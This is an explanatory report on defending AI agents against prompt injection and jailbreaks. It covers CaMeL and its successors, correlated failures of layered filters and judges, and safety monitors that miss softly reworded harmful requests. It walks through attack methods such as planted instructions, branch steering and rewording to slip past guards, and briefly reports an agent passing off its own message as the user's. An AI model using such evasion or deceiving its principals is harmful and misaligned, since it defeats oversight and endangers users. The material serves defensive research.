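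Willison called this solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and makes the assistant less pleasant to use. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found a gap in its security. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and an instruction planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then carries out its original plan and sends the document to the attacker.

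### The inbox example in CaMeL

The DeepMind researchers' remedy is CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning" (Debenedetti et al., 2025). It keeps the two models and tracks where each value came from. Willison (2025) explains it with a short email task in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and the inbox example works in much the same way. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to summarise the morning's email and send the summary to Dana, whose address is in one of the messages.

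1. The privileged model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the email. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python:

```
emails  = read_inbox(since="today")
summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise these", emails)
address = ask_quarantined("Find Dana's address", emails)
send_email(to=address, body=summary)
```

2. CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs this program, fetches the forty messages. It attaches labels, called capabilities, that record where each message came from and who may read it.
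3. The quarantined model reads the messages, including the stranger's hidden instruction to forward them. Even if the instruction fools it completely, it can only return text. The interpreter gives the summary the same labels as the emails it came from.
4. The quarantined model looks for Dana's address, and the planted text makes it return the stranger's. The interpreter labels this address as coming from the emails too.
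5. Before the program sends anything, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool call and its labels and either allows or denies it. A sensible policy requires a trusted recipient who may read everything in the message. The stranger's address fails both tests, so the software blocks the email or asks the employee.

If the employee had asked only for a summary, the program would have had no sending step for the planted instruction to redirect.

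The labels show where an address came from, but not whether it is the right one. Dana's real address also came from an email, so it has the same label as a false one. If Dana is not on the list of trusted recipients, the employee gets a prompt even when nobody has attacked the system.

### What follows from untrusted data, and what doesn't

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the central guarantee as control-flow integrity. The agent can make only the tool calls specified in its program, in the order and under the conditions set there, and the program is written before the agent reads any untrusted data. That data may determine which of the program's branches runs, but can't add a new one. Policies extend the protection to the contents of a call, such as the recipient of an email, but they block only what their writers thought to forbid.

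The guarantee doesn't cover false summaries. The stranger's email could make the quarantined model write that a supplier has changed banks, and the assistant would send this to Dana from the employee's account. An attacker can also do harm through a branch the program permits. If the program pays an invoice whenever the quarantined model finds that a manager approved it, the attacker only has to make the invoice look approved.

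Some requests tell the agent to follow untrusted text. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to pay a bill as a file instructs, and the attack replaces the file's contents with a different payment request. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) notes that this was one of two attacks that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation, and that CaMeL's designers consider it outside what the system protects against. In the other, the agent only quoted a hotel review, which the benchmark counted as a success for the attacker. CaMeL also trusts the user's requests, so it does not protect against jailbreaks.

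The guarantee also depends on the interpreter tracking every value correctly, and Garby and colleagues found cases where it doesn't. CaMeL labels a variable as secret if a secret causes the program to change it, but not if the secret causes the program to leave it alone, even though an unchanged variable can reveal just as much. CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop outside the tracked code, so a series of blocked attempts can reveal a secret bit by bit. An attacker can't simply order the privileged model to write a leaking program, because that model never reads the attacker's text. Still, these gaps mean the software guarantees less than the design does.

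### The loss of completed tasks

AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for such systems, contains 97 harmless tasks in a simulated office, chat service, bank and travel agency, along with attacks planted in the data. The CaMeL researchers wrote that their approach "effectively solves" it. Later tests by other groups support this for security, but show a large loss of completed tasks. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks with two models, and compared it with Randori, an agent they built themselves and ran with three:

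| System | Successful attacks, of completed runs | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | 5 of 622 | 67% and 71% |
| CaMeL with policies | 0 of 588 | 38% with both models |
| Randori | 2 of 1,296 | 65% to 75% |
| Randori without exceptions (two models) | 0 of 864 | 54% and 63% |

Even without policies, CaMeL stopped more than 99% of the attacks, partly because in about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool that the program for the user's task would never call. Two such attacks succeeded anyway, on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model had written a program that carried out whatever the file requested, which let the attacker control the agent's actions.

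Adding policies stopped the remaining attacks but cut the number of completed tasks nearly in half. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff on the full benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw, which lets the agent keep choosing its next step as it works, completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their test, which may have reduced the number of tasks it completed. For example, its privileged model needs the exact format of each tool's output in advance, because it writes the program before any tool has run.

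Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. It completed more tasks than CaMeL did with policies on, even when Randori could make no exceptions. Allowing exceptions, which Garby and colleagues call endorsements, raised the share of tasks completed by 10 to 13 percentage points. When the planning model writes the program, it can approve a specific piece of untrusted data for a specific use, such as a payment detail from a file the user named. It does this before the agent reads anything untrusted, so an attacker can't persuade it to make an exception. It also tests the program in an artificial environment, where error messages can't contain an attacker's text or a real secret. Both successful attacks exploited the task of following a file's payment instructions. Garby and colleagues used the proof-checking language Lean to prove that labelled data can't influence anything its labels forbid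 unless a program endorses it, except that it can affect whether the program finishes. The proof covers the interpreter itself, which rules out errors like those in CaMeL's tracking, but it doesn't ensure that the planning model will grant exceptions sensibly.

Policies can also waste work if they block a program only near the end. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a step that checks the whole program before any tool runs. It can enforce rules about order, such as requiring an agent to get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. If a program could break a rule, the checker returns an example of how, and the privileged model uses it to repair the program. The check covers every path the program could take, but also some that could never occur, so it sometimes rejects safe programs.

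### Teams of agents

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent and doesn't automatically extend to agents that give one another work. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of agents that each ran CaMeL. One read a database, another sent messages, and a coordinator instructed both. The user asked the team to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, but someone had planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator didn't obey the planted instruction, but it passed on the summary containing it when it instructed the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated everything in the coordinator's message as the user's request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Claude Fable 5.1 exploited the same weakness when it started a new agent with a message falsely presented as the user's.

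The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They tested it with five models on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, without any policies. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. Without protection, most of the successful attacks were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack. The researchers warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might do better against GPT-5.5. That warning matters less for control-flow integrity, which doesn't depend on how an attack is worded.

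On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because a task turned out, partway through, to need a step that the agent's program didn't include.

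### Agents that operate a screen

The same problem is much worse for an agent that clicks on a screen, because its planner has to prepare for windows and pop-ups it can't see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a branch for each situation it could foresee. The programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches on AgentDojo.

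The paper reports that the system keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, but this figure allows five attempts per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 tasks without protection. The protected version completed 62 of those within five attempts and only 31 on the first. A real user would also need some way to tell which attempt had worked.

Having so many branches gives an attacker more opportunities to choose which one the agent takes, an attack Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one demonstration, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it and landed on the attacker's site. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and having a second model check, but attacks got past both defences. Ordinary CaMeL policies help little here because a click, unlike a call to a sending tool, has no fixed meaning. *Securing Computer-Use Agents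 Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a successor to CaMeL called COBRA, which assigns each branch its permitted destinations and tools in advance. Nothing the agent sees on the screen can extend that list. If the task depends on a sensitive value that no authorised source can supply, the system asks the user for it before starting.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

An employee who writes "do what the checklist in the HR email asks" wants the agent to take its next steps from an email. CaMeL has to write its program before it reads the checklist, so it will either fail or write a program that follows the email's instructions, as happened in the banking test. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests this kind of work with 60 open-ended tasks that require the agent to change its plan and use helpful instructions from third parties. CaMeL and other defences that depend on an initial plan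 completed far fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. Some text filters did even worse and completed almost none, because they couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones.

Some designers accept this restriction. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by eleven researchers who propose patterns that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. The researchers consider the added security worth this loss.

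Foerster and colleagues argue that many tasks only appear to require constant replanning, and that a good enough planner can plan in advance for what might happen. Stronger models lost less in the multi-agent tests, which supports this argument, but much of the loss remained in the screen tests. Foerster and colleagues also tested Fides, a Microsoft system that calls the planner again after every step but hides untrusted text from it. Fides completed about as many tasks as CaMeL. Compared with an unprotected agent, CaMeL used about twice as many tokens and Fides used almost 30 times as many.

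Better planning can't help when the task itself requires something a sound policy would forbid. Garby and colleagues describe a similar system called TypeGuard. With its policies on, it completed 8 of the 21 tasks in AgentDojo's chat tests, down from 15 with them off. Its designers concluded that many of those tasks would violate any secure policy, and suggested asking the user to confirm them. Such a system would need to ask rarely enough that people still read the question.

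## Do separate layers fail on the same attacks?

Every defence described so far misses some attacks, so developers usually combine several and count on one to catch what another misses. Yet according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The usual argument for layers multiplies their miss rates. If one layer misses 10% of attacks, and a second misses 10% of those that get past the first, only 1% get past both. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) extends the example to ten such layers, which would all fail together only once in ten billion cases. But if all ten failed under the same conditions, they would still fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them would add no protection.

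### When miss rates multiply

Multiplying miss rates is correct only if the layers' errors are independent. For two layers that examine the same input, the general formula is

share missed by both = p1 × p2 + φ × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

Here p1 and p2 are the two miss rates, and φ (phi) is the failure correlation. It is 0 if the misses have no association and 1 if both layers miss exactly the same attacks. The formula follows from the definition of a correlation, so it holds however the layers work. For two layers that each miss 10%, the square root is 0.09:

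| φ | Attacks missed by both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between the layers' failures nearly doubles the number of attacks that get through both. At 0.4, more than four times as many get through as would if the layers failed independently, although the second layer still stops over half of what the first one misses. Correlated layers can therefore be worth having, but they help less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

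A low φ can be misleading when one layer is much stronger than the other. Suppose a strong layer misses 1% of attacks and a weak one misses 50%, including every attack the strong one misses. The weak layer adds no protection, but φ is only about 0.1 because the weak layer also misses many attacks that the strong one catches. Measuring what a layer contributes requires counting the attacks that only it stops.

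### Why layers might share failures

Some attacks are harder to catch than others. Suppose that a tenth of attacks are hard, and that each of two layers misses 64% of the hard ones and 4% of the rest. Each layer then misses 10% overall. Even if their errors on any particular attack are independent, both layers miss 4.2% of attacks, rather than the 1% you would get by multiplying their overall miss rates, because most of their misses fall on the same small group of attacks.

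Software engineers encountered this problem long before language models existed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

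Language models learn from much of the same text, which gives them another reason to make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a study of programs written by twelve models for 224 problems. A majority vote among five of the programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. Models that act as judges also share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models labelled the same 1,000 items, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Together, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes.

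Layers can also depend on the same model. For example, an attack that changes how a model represents a request may defeat both the model's refusal and an activation probe. Two classifiers fine-tuned from the same base model may also inherit the same weaknesses.

An attacker can look for weaknesses that the layers share. The correlation between two layers' failures depends on which attacks they face, and the attacker chooses those. *CivicShield* (2026), which describes a seven-layer system for government chatbots, first estimates the system's security by multiplying the layers' miss rates. It then concedes that three of the layers rely on understanding the meaning of the text, so an attack that gets past one of them may get past the others.

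### Combining filters against known jailbreaks

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, measured how much combining filters helps. They tested five effective jailbreak methods, chosen from a pool of 19, on two old models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, protected by various combinations of defences. The best single input filter cut the attacks' success by an average of 79.9%, and three input filters together cut it by 94.2%.

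Multiplying the published results for individual filters gives a rough estimate of what independent filters would have achieved:

| Combination | Success remaining if errors were independent | Success actually remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Two input filters | 9% | 13.3% |
| Three input filters | 3% | 5.8% |
| Two output filters | 10% | 16.3% |
| Three output filters | 3% | 13.3% |
| Two input and two output filters | 3% | 5.4% |

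The estimates are approximate because Luo and Han averaged the reductions over five attacks, but the pattern is fairly clear. For the last row, the estimate multiplies the measured results for the two pairs. Each combination beat its best member but let more attacks succeed than if its members had failed independently. Output filters overlapped the most, and adding a third barely helped. Two input filters with two output filters worked much better than three output filters, probably because the two kinds examine different text.

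Luo and Han also tried their recommended combinations on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The two larger combinations cut attack success by 92% to 100%, though nobody had adapted the attacks to the filters. These combinations also blocked 7% to 8% of 250 harmless prompts written to look risky, none of which the models had refused without the filters.

### Seven layers against an attacker who adapts

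Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did let the attacker adapt. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023:

- a guard model, which is a separate language model that classifies prompts and answers;
- two activation probes, which read different layers of Vicuna;
- a filter that flags improbable strings of text, and another that flags unusual tokens;
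- a system prompt that encourages refusals;
- a wrapper that makes several copies of the prompt with random typing errors, has the model answer each, and goes with the majority.

An attacking program then searched for prompts that would get Vicuna to answer 100 harmful requests. It ran a separate search against each safeguard, using knowledge of how that safeguard worked.

The researchers distinguish three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the same harmful requests get past two safeguards when the attacker may write a different prompt for each. The second is whether two safeguards miss the same prompt. The third is what gets through when someone attacks the whole stack. The formula for joint misses applies only when both safeguards see the same prompt, and only attacks on the whole stack measure what a deployed product would face.

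The experiment found no evidence that any two safeguards shared a weakness of their own. For the fifteen pairs that did not include the guard model, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The researchers also ran the attack three times against Vicuna with no safeguards, and the successes in any two of these runs correlated at 0.620 on average. This baseline correlation could come only from the attack, the requests and the grading. No pair of safeguards exceeded it by more than 0.026, and the three baseline estimates differed from one another by more than that, by up to 0.094.

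Much of the correlation arose because Vicuna complies more readily with requests on some subjects than on others, whichever safeguards are used. Adjusting for how often each request had succeeded without safeguards reduced the average correlation among the fifteen pairs from 0.585 to 0.171. The safeguards still aren't independent in practice, because the requests that succeed easily get past several of them. The drop suggests that training the model to resist those requests might reduce joint failures more than replacing one safeguard with another.

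The researchers next gave all seven safeguards the same 800 prompts, collected from the different searches. One of the probes and the filter for improbable text had a correlation of exactly 1, but only because neither had blocked a single prompt. Four of the seven safeguards almost always passed on Vicuna's own answer unchanged. The researchers had set the probes and text filters to block only about 1% of ordinary instructions, and the attacker had learned to stay below their thresholds. The filter for improbable text did block every prompt in another test, where the attack relied on a meaningless string of characters rather than fluent text.

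The guard model alone cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. All seven safeguards together cut it to 2%, a difference too small to be meaningful. Without the guard model, the other six together cut the rate only to 57%. The best of those six cut it to 65% by itself, so adding the other five lowered it by only about 7 percentage points. A developer who had tested each of the six separately and counted only the requests that got past all of them would have predicted a rate of 47%. The researchers also attacked four pairs of safeguards directly, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

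The guard model was less effective against another kind of attack, in which a language model read Vicuna's replies and reworded the request. This attack succeeded 19% of the time against the guard, despite trying only about a thirtieth as many prompts as the original attack. It had succeeded 22% of the time with no safeguards, so the guard seems to have made little difference. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the guard detected the stock phrases the original attack put around a request, but classified many of the reworded requests as harmless. A developer who had seen only the original result would have thought the guard almost sufficient on its own.

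Vicuna's age and weakness limit what one can infer about current products. The researchers chose a weak model because they couldn't measure whether safeguards fail together if attacks rarely succeeded. When they repeated the experiment on Llama 2, which refuses more readily, the undefended attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests. The baseline correlation between runs then varied from 0.17 to 0.50, too much for a useful comparison between pairs. Adjusting for the difficulty of the requests removed only 34% of the correlation. On a current model that resists nearly everything, there would be even fewer successful attacks to analyze. The study also covers only jailbreaks in a single message, so its correlations are not direct evidence about prompt injection.

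### Rules and judges on agent actions

Filters on an agent's actions have been easier to compare, because researchers can give every filter the same list of actions. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, collected 1,119 proposed actions, such as shell commands and changes to cloud settings, of which 560 were dangerous enough that a filter should have blocked them. Yang tested one layer of 174 rules, which search the text of an action for dangerous patterns, and four language models acting as judges (three Claude models and GPT-5.5).

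Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 dangerous actions. If their misses had been independent, both judges would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, or 29 actions. By the formula above, the correlation between their misses is about 0.43. The rules missed slightly more than either judge, 13.4%, but only 1.3% of the actions, or seven, got past both the rules and one of the judges, compared with the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

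To compare stacks whose layers have different miss rates, Yang asks how many independent layers would have produced the same result:

equivalent layers = ln(share that all layers missed) ÷ ln(typical miss rate)

The typical miss rate is the geometric mean, which for two layers is the square root of p1 × p2. Two independent layers jointly miss the square of this rate, so the formula gives exactly 2. Two layers with equal miss rates that miss exactly the same actions give 1. The results for the two stacks are:

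| Stack | Typical miss rate | Missed by both | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.54% | 5.18% | ln 0.0518 ÷ ln 0.1054 = 1.32 |
| Rules and one judge | 11.88% | 1.25% | ln 0.0125 ÷ ln 0.1188 = 2.06 |

Adding the second judge was thus worth about a third of an independent layer, while the rules and a judge together were worth two independent layers. The estimate for the rules and a judge is slightly above 2, but the excess doesn't mean much because the estimate depends on only seven attacks that both missed. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.5.

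Using judges from different companies hardly helped. Yang added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and its pairs with the other judges were worth between 1.3 and 1.4 layers, much like pairs of Claude models. If judges made the same errors because they came from the same company, adding the DeepSeek judge should have helped more. The result fits better with the other explanations, that some actions are hard for any language model to judge or that models from different companies learn from similar data. Yang tried to separate these causes but could not. Difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on the method.

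A layer's accuracy on its own was also a poor guide to what it added. For each of the four possible sets of three judges, Yang counted the dangerous actions that all three missed and an additional layer caught. Summed over the four sets, the rules caught 86 and a fourth judge caught 22. These totals treat an action as missed if a judge referred it to a human. If referrals count as catches, the totals are 31 and 21. Yang then added rules for cloud services to the rule layer. This cut the layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the stack caught nothing new because the judges were already catching those actions.

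No attacker adapted to the rules or judges, which seriously limits the finding that they fail almost independently. If an attacker words every harmful command to match none of the rules, the stack's miss rate rises from 1.3% to at least the judge's 10.5%, and may rise further if the wording also misleads the judge.

The rules did badly on unfamiliar material even without an attacker. They missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in the collections that the project had used to tune or repair them, which supplied most of the test actions. On a third collection, which covered areas such as cloud identity and software supply chains, they missed 52.9%. A layer that misses half of the dangerous actions can only halve the number that get past its partner, even if the two layers' errors are independent. On a set of commands from another research team, every layer missed most cases, and the overlap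 between the rules' misses and the judges' misses was about halfway between what independence would produce and complete overlap.

These rules depend on how an attacker words a command. Yang did not test limits that ignore wording, such as a list of approved recipients. Those limits would probably share even fewer failures with a judge, at least for the harms they cover.

### Training methods that fail together

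Dung and Mai apply the same reasoning to methods for training a safe model. They check seven methods against seven conditions under which a method might fail. For example, the model might learn to behave well only during training, or narrow training on something like insecure code might make it misbehave much more widely.

Three of the seven methods share almost all of their weaknesses: reinforcement learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and training a strong model on a weaker one's supervision. All three adjust a pretrained model in much the same way and rely on answers being easier to judge than to produce. Methods that work differently have different weaknesses. For example, Dung and Mai think that directly changing a model's internal representations could guard against the effects of narrow training, but that a model that had become deceptive early on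 might defeat it. But six of the seven methods are vulnerable if the model generalises from its safety training in a dangerous way.

Dung and Mai call their comparison highly exploratory. They judged each combination from the literature and ran no experiments, and they were concerned with catastrophic misbehaviour by the model itself, not manipulation by outsiders. But the idea also applies to manipulation. A developer who trains a model to refuse harmful requests and then trains it to rank its instructions has used similar methods to add both protections to the same weights. A new style of attack that falls outside the training data for one may well fall outside the data for the other.

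### Layers that interfere with one another

Even independent layers can do worse together than separately, because one layer may change the input to the next. SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, adds typing errors to copies of a prompt, as the wrapper around Vicuna does. The errors disrupt attacks that rely on an exact string of characters, but an attack that uses a fictional scenario still makes sense with a few letters changed.

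*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested SmoothLLM on 100 such fluent jailbreaks. Microsoft's Phi-4 complied with 24 of them without the defence and 38 with it. The researchers suggest that the errors SmoothLLM adds preserve the request's meaning but make it look less like the requests Phi-4 learned to refuse. This may be enough to make a model comply if it was already close to doing so, but does not affect one that refuses firmly.

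If SmoothLLM had no effect, an increase as large as the one on Phi-4 would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But Pratap and colleagues compared 30 combinations of model and defence, so one such result would not be surprising even if no defence did any harm. In 11 of the 30, the attack succeeded more often with the defence than without it, though many of the differences were small. Alotaibi and Ahmed found a hint of the same effect with a similar wrapper. On one set of prompts, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 42% without the wrapper and 53% with it, though this difference could also be chance. The wrapper helped on Vicuna. Altering prompts may therefore protect some models and weaken others, so a developer has to test the defence and the model together.

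Layers can also combine to make a model refuse harmless requests. Vicuna on its own refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the seven safeguards one at a time, the model refused 60 of these prompts under at least one safeguard. With the safeguards combined, it refused 83, including 23 that it had not refused under any single safeguard. It also refused 398 of a separate set of 400 harmless prompts with the combined safeguards.

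For agents, interference can prevent the work from getting done at all. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DefenseComposer*, tested 65 different combinations of 13 defences against prompt injection, along with an undefended agent. They used tasks from AgentDojo and ran the agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash. For three of the combinations, they also wrote attacks against the complete stack:

| Defences | Harmless tasks completed | Success of fixed attacks | Success of tailored attacks |
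|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% | not applicable |
| Boundary markers and a restricted set of tools | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8.0% |
| An action checker and a text cleaner | 50.0% | 0.0% | 11.0% |
| Text marking, two text cleaners and an action checker | 5.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% |

The stack of four layers stopped every fixed attack but completed only two of 40 harmless tasks. Chen and colleagues attributed 30 of the 38 failures to interactions between the layers. Only six matched a failure that one layer had caused on its own.

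The interactions were often mundane. In one task, the agent had to copy the title "Help me" from one file to another. A layer that marks untrusted text added a string of symbols after each word, which made the title long enough for a text cleaner to examine. The cleaner removed "Help" because it looked like an instruction, so the agent wrote only "me". When the researchers ran the cleaner before the marker, the agent copied the full title. In another task, the marking layer added its symbols to a file's identification number, so the tool reported that the file did not exist.

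Some of this damage can be repaired. When Chen and colleagues changed the stack of four to record where each piece of cleaned text had come from, it completed 35% of the harmless tasks instead of 5%, and the fixed attacks still failed. They also turned their repairs into rules for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on GPT-6 Astra. On six stacks that had not been used to write the rules, Codex's repairs raised the share of harmless tasks completed to 100%, compared with 85.4% without the rules.

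Doubling the stack from two layers to four made the agent nearly useless, but attacks tailored to each stack succeeded 8% of the time against both. Many of the successful attacks that an automated search found resembled ordinary data that the task required, such as changed billing details or an updated contact link, rather than commands, so the text cleaners had little to recognise.

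## What does a filter add to a model that already resists most attacks?

The model is itself a layer of defence, and often the strongest one, so a filter around it prevents harm only where the model would have given way. Developers usually report a filter's recall, the share of all harmful requests it catches, and this can hide how few of the important cases it covers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and answers the other 10:

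| | Model refuses | Model answers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Filter catches | 85 | 3 | 88 |
| Filter misses | 5 | 7 | 12 |

The filter has a recall of 88%. A developer who multiplied the model's 10% failure rate by the filter's 12% miss rate would expect about one harmful answer to get through. In fact seven do, because

harmful answers = requests the model answers × (1 − recall on those requests)

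Suppose a second filter caught only 60 of the 90 requests the model refused, but 8 of the 10 it answered. Its recall would be 68%, which is worse than the first filter's on a benchmark, but it would protect people better because only two requests would get past both the filter and the model.

The same arithmetic applies to false positives. In the earlier example of a service with a million requests a day, a filter that blocked 1% of harmless requests stopped more than a hundred of them for every harmful request it caught. If that filter caught the same harmful requests as the first filter here, it would block more than 3,300 harmless requests for every harmful answer it prevented.

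Catching a request the model would have refused still has a little value. It can show the operator which accounts to investigate, and a model that refuses once may answer on the tenth try. But it should count for less than stopping an answer the model was about to give.

### One request in three wordings

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured recall separately on the requests a model answers. Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and had a language model rewrite them so that each existed in three versions. The blunt version states the harmful aim outright, the direct version names the action in neutral words, and the indirect version only implies the aim, for instance by asking about a character in a story. Two people read 100 of these sets. One judged that all three versions asked for the same thing in 97% of the sets,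 and the other in 100%.

Google's open model Gemma-4-31B then responded eight times to each version. Karne counted a request as answered if at least one of the eight responses gave the harmful help. Gemma answered 12 of the 647 requests when they were blunt, 71 when direct and 340 when indirect. In all, it refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in a softer one. For 297 of those 344, two automatic graders both still rated at least one answer harmful when they compared it with the original request.

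Karne put the same requests to seven monitors, a term that covers both filters and probes. Four were guard models, which read the text of the request. The other three used Gemma's activations. Two of these were trained probes, and the third, Latent Guard, compares a request's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless examples. Karne set each monitor to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts. On the indirect versions, they performed as follows:

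| Monitor | Caught, of requests Gemma refused | Caught, of requests Gemma answered | Ratio | Missed, of the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 3.2 | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 3.2 | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 2.8 | 261 |

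(The last column counts requests that a monitor missed in a wording that Gemma answered.)

Every monitor did worse on the requests that Gemma answered. Without a monitor, Gemma answered 53% of the indirect requests. Llama Guard 3 would have reduced that to about 50%, and gpt-oss-safeguard, the best of the seven, to about 24%. But Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the direct versions, so a benchmark of direct requests would make it look excellent. The ratio of 1.1 for gpt-oss-safeguard may also make it look better than it is. Its ratio on the direct versions was 2.0, and its verdicts changed from run to run on 17% to 25% of requests, so Karne used the majority verdict from three runs.

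The problem also doesn't show up in AUROC, a common summary score that measures how likely a monitor is to score a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Six of the seven monitors scored 0.83 or more on the indirect requests, where guessing would score 0.5. But a monitor can rank requests well and still score most of the harmful ones below a threshold strict enough to rarely flag ordinary users. Even when Karne loosened the threshold to flag 10% of harmless prompts, the four guard models missed more than a third of the 344 requests on average.

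The guards may have caught fewer of the requests that Gemma answered because those requests were milder than the ones it refused. Karne checked this by dividing the indirect requests into eight categories of harm, such as fraud and violence. In every category, the four guards' combined recall was 1.13 to 1.88 times as high on refused requests as on answered ones. Severity can still vary within a category, but it can't explain why the same request became harder to catch as its wording softened. A second model, Qwen3-32B, answered even more of the indirect requests (482), and the best guard missed 195 of the 470 that Qwen answered only when they were worded more softly.

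### Adding a second monitor

Combining monitors helped little. The best pair was WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard. When either could block a request, they missed 108 of the 344, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. But the pair also flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone would have missed only 116 at that rate. When Karne made both thresholds stricter so that the pair flagged 1%, it missed 163. Averaging the two monitors' scores worked better and missed 133. None of the other 20 pairs beat the best single monitor by either method, and all seven monitors together missed 184.

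Karne attributes this to a shared blind spot, and 15 of the 21 pairs did miss more requests together than they would have if their errors were independent. But the shared limit on false positives, which requires stricter thresholds, seems to matter at least as much. At those thresholds, each monitor misses such a large share of the requests that the best pair would have missed 149 even with independent errors, hardly fewer than the best single monitor.

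### Blunt wording as a sign of harm

Karne looked for the cause in Gemma's activations. The difference between the average activations for 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts gives a direction, and a request's position along it roughly measures how harmful the model represents the request to be. Karne measured this position in standard deviations of the positions for ordinary prompts. Requests that Gemma refused averaged between 3.1 and 4.9, depending on the wording, while those it answered averaged between 1.2 and 1.5. The softer versions that Gemma answered were on average 3.8 standard deviations lower along this direction than the blunt versions of the same 344 requests.

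Latent Guard flags a request when this same reading exceeds a threshold of 2.1 standard deviations. The reading drops on requests that Gemma answers, so Latent Guard catches most of the requests Gemma refuses but misses most of the ones it answers. Guard models don't have access to Gemma's activations, but Karne found a similar drop inside Qwen3Guard when the wording softened.

To test whether wording alone could change a verdict, Karne altered Qwen3Guard's activations directly and left the text as it was. Half of the requests supplied the average shift from indirect to blunt wording. Karne then added this shift, in varying strength, to indirect requests from the other half that Gemma had answered:

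new activation = old activation + α × (size of a typical shift) × (direction of the average shift)

With α = 1, the activations move as far as they typically would if someone rewrote the request bluntly. The table gives the share of requests that Qwen3Guard flagged:

| α | Shift from harmful requests | Same, without its harm component | Shift from harmless requests | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
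| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

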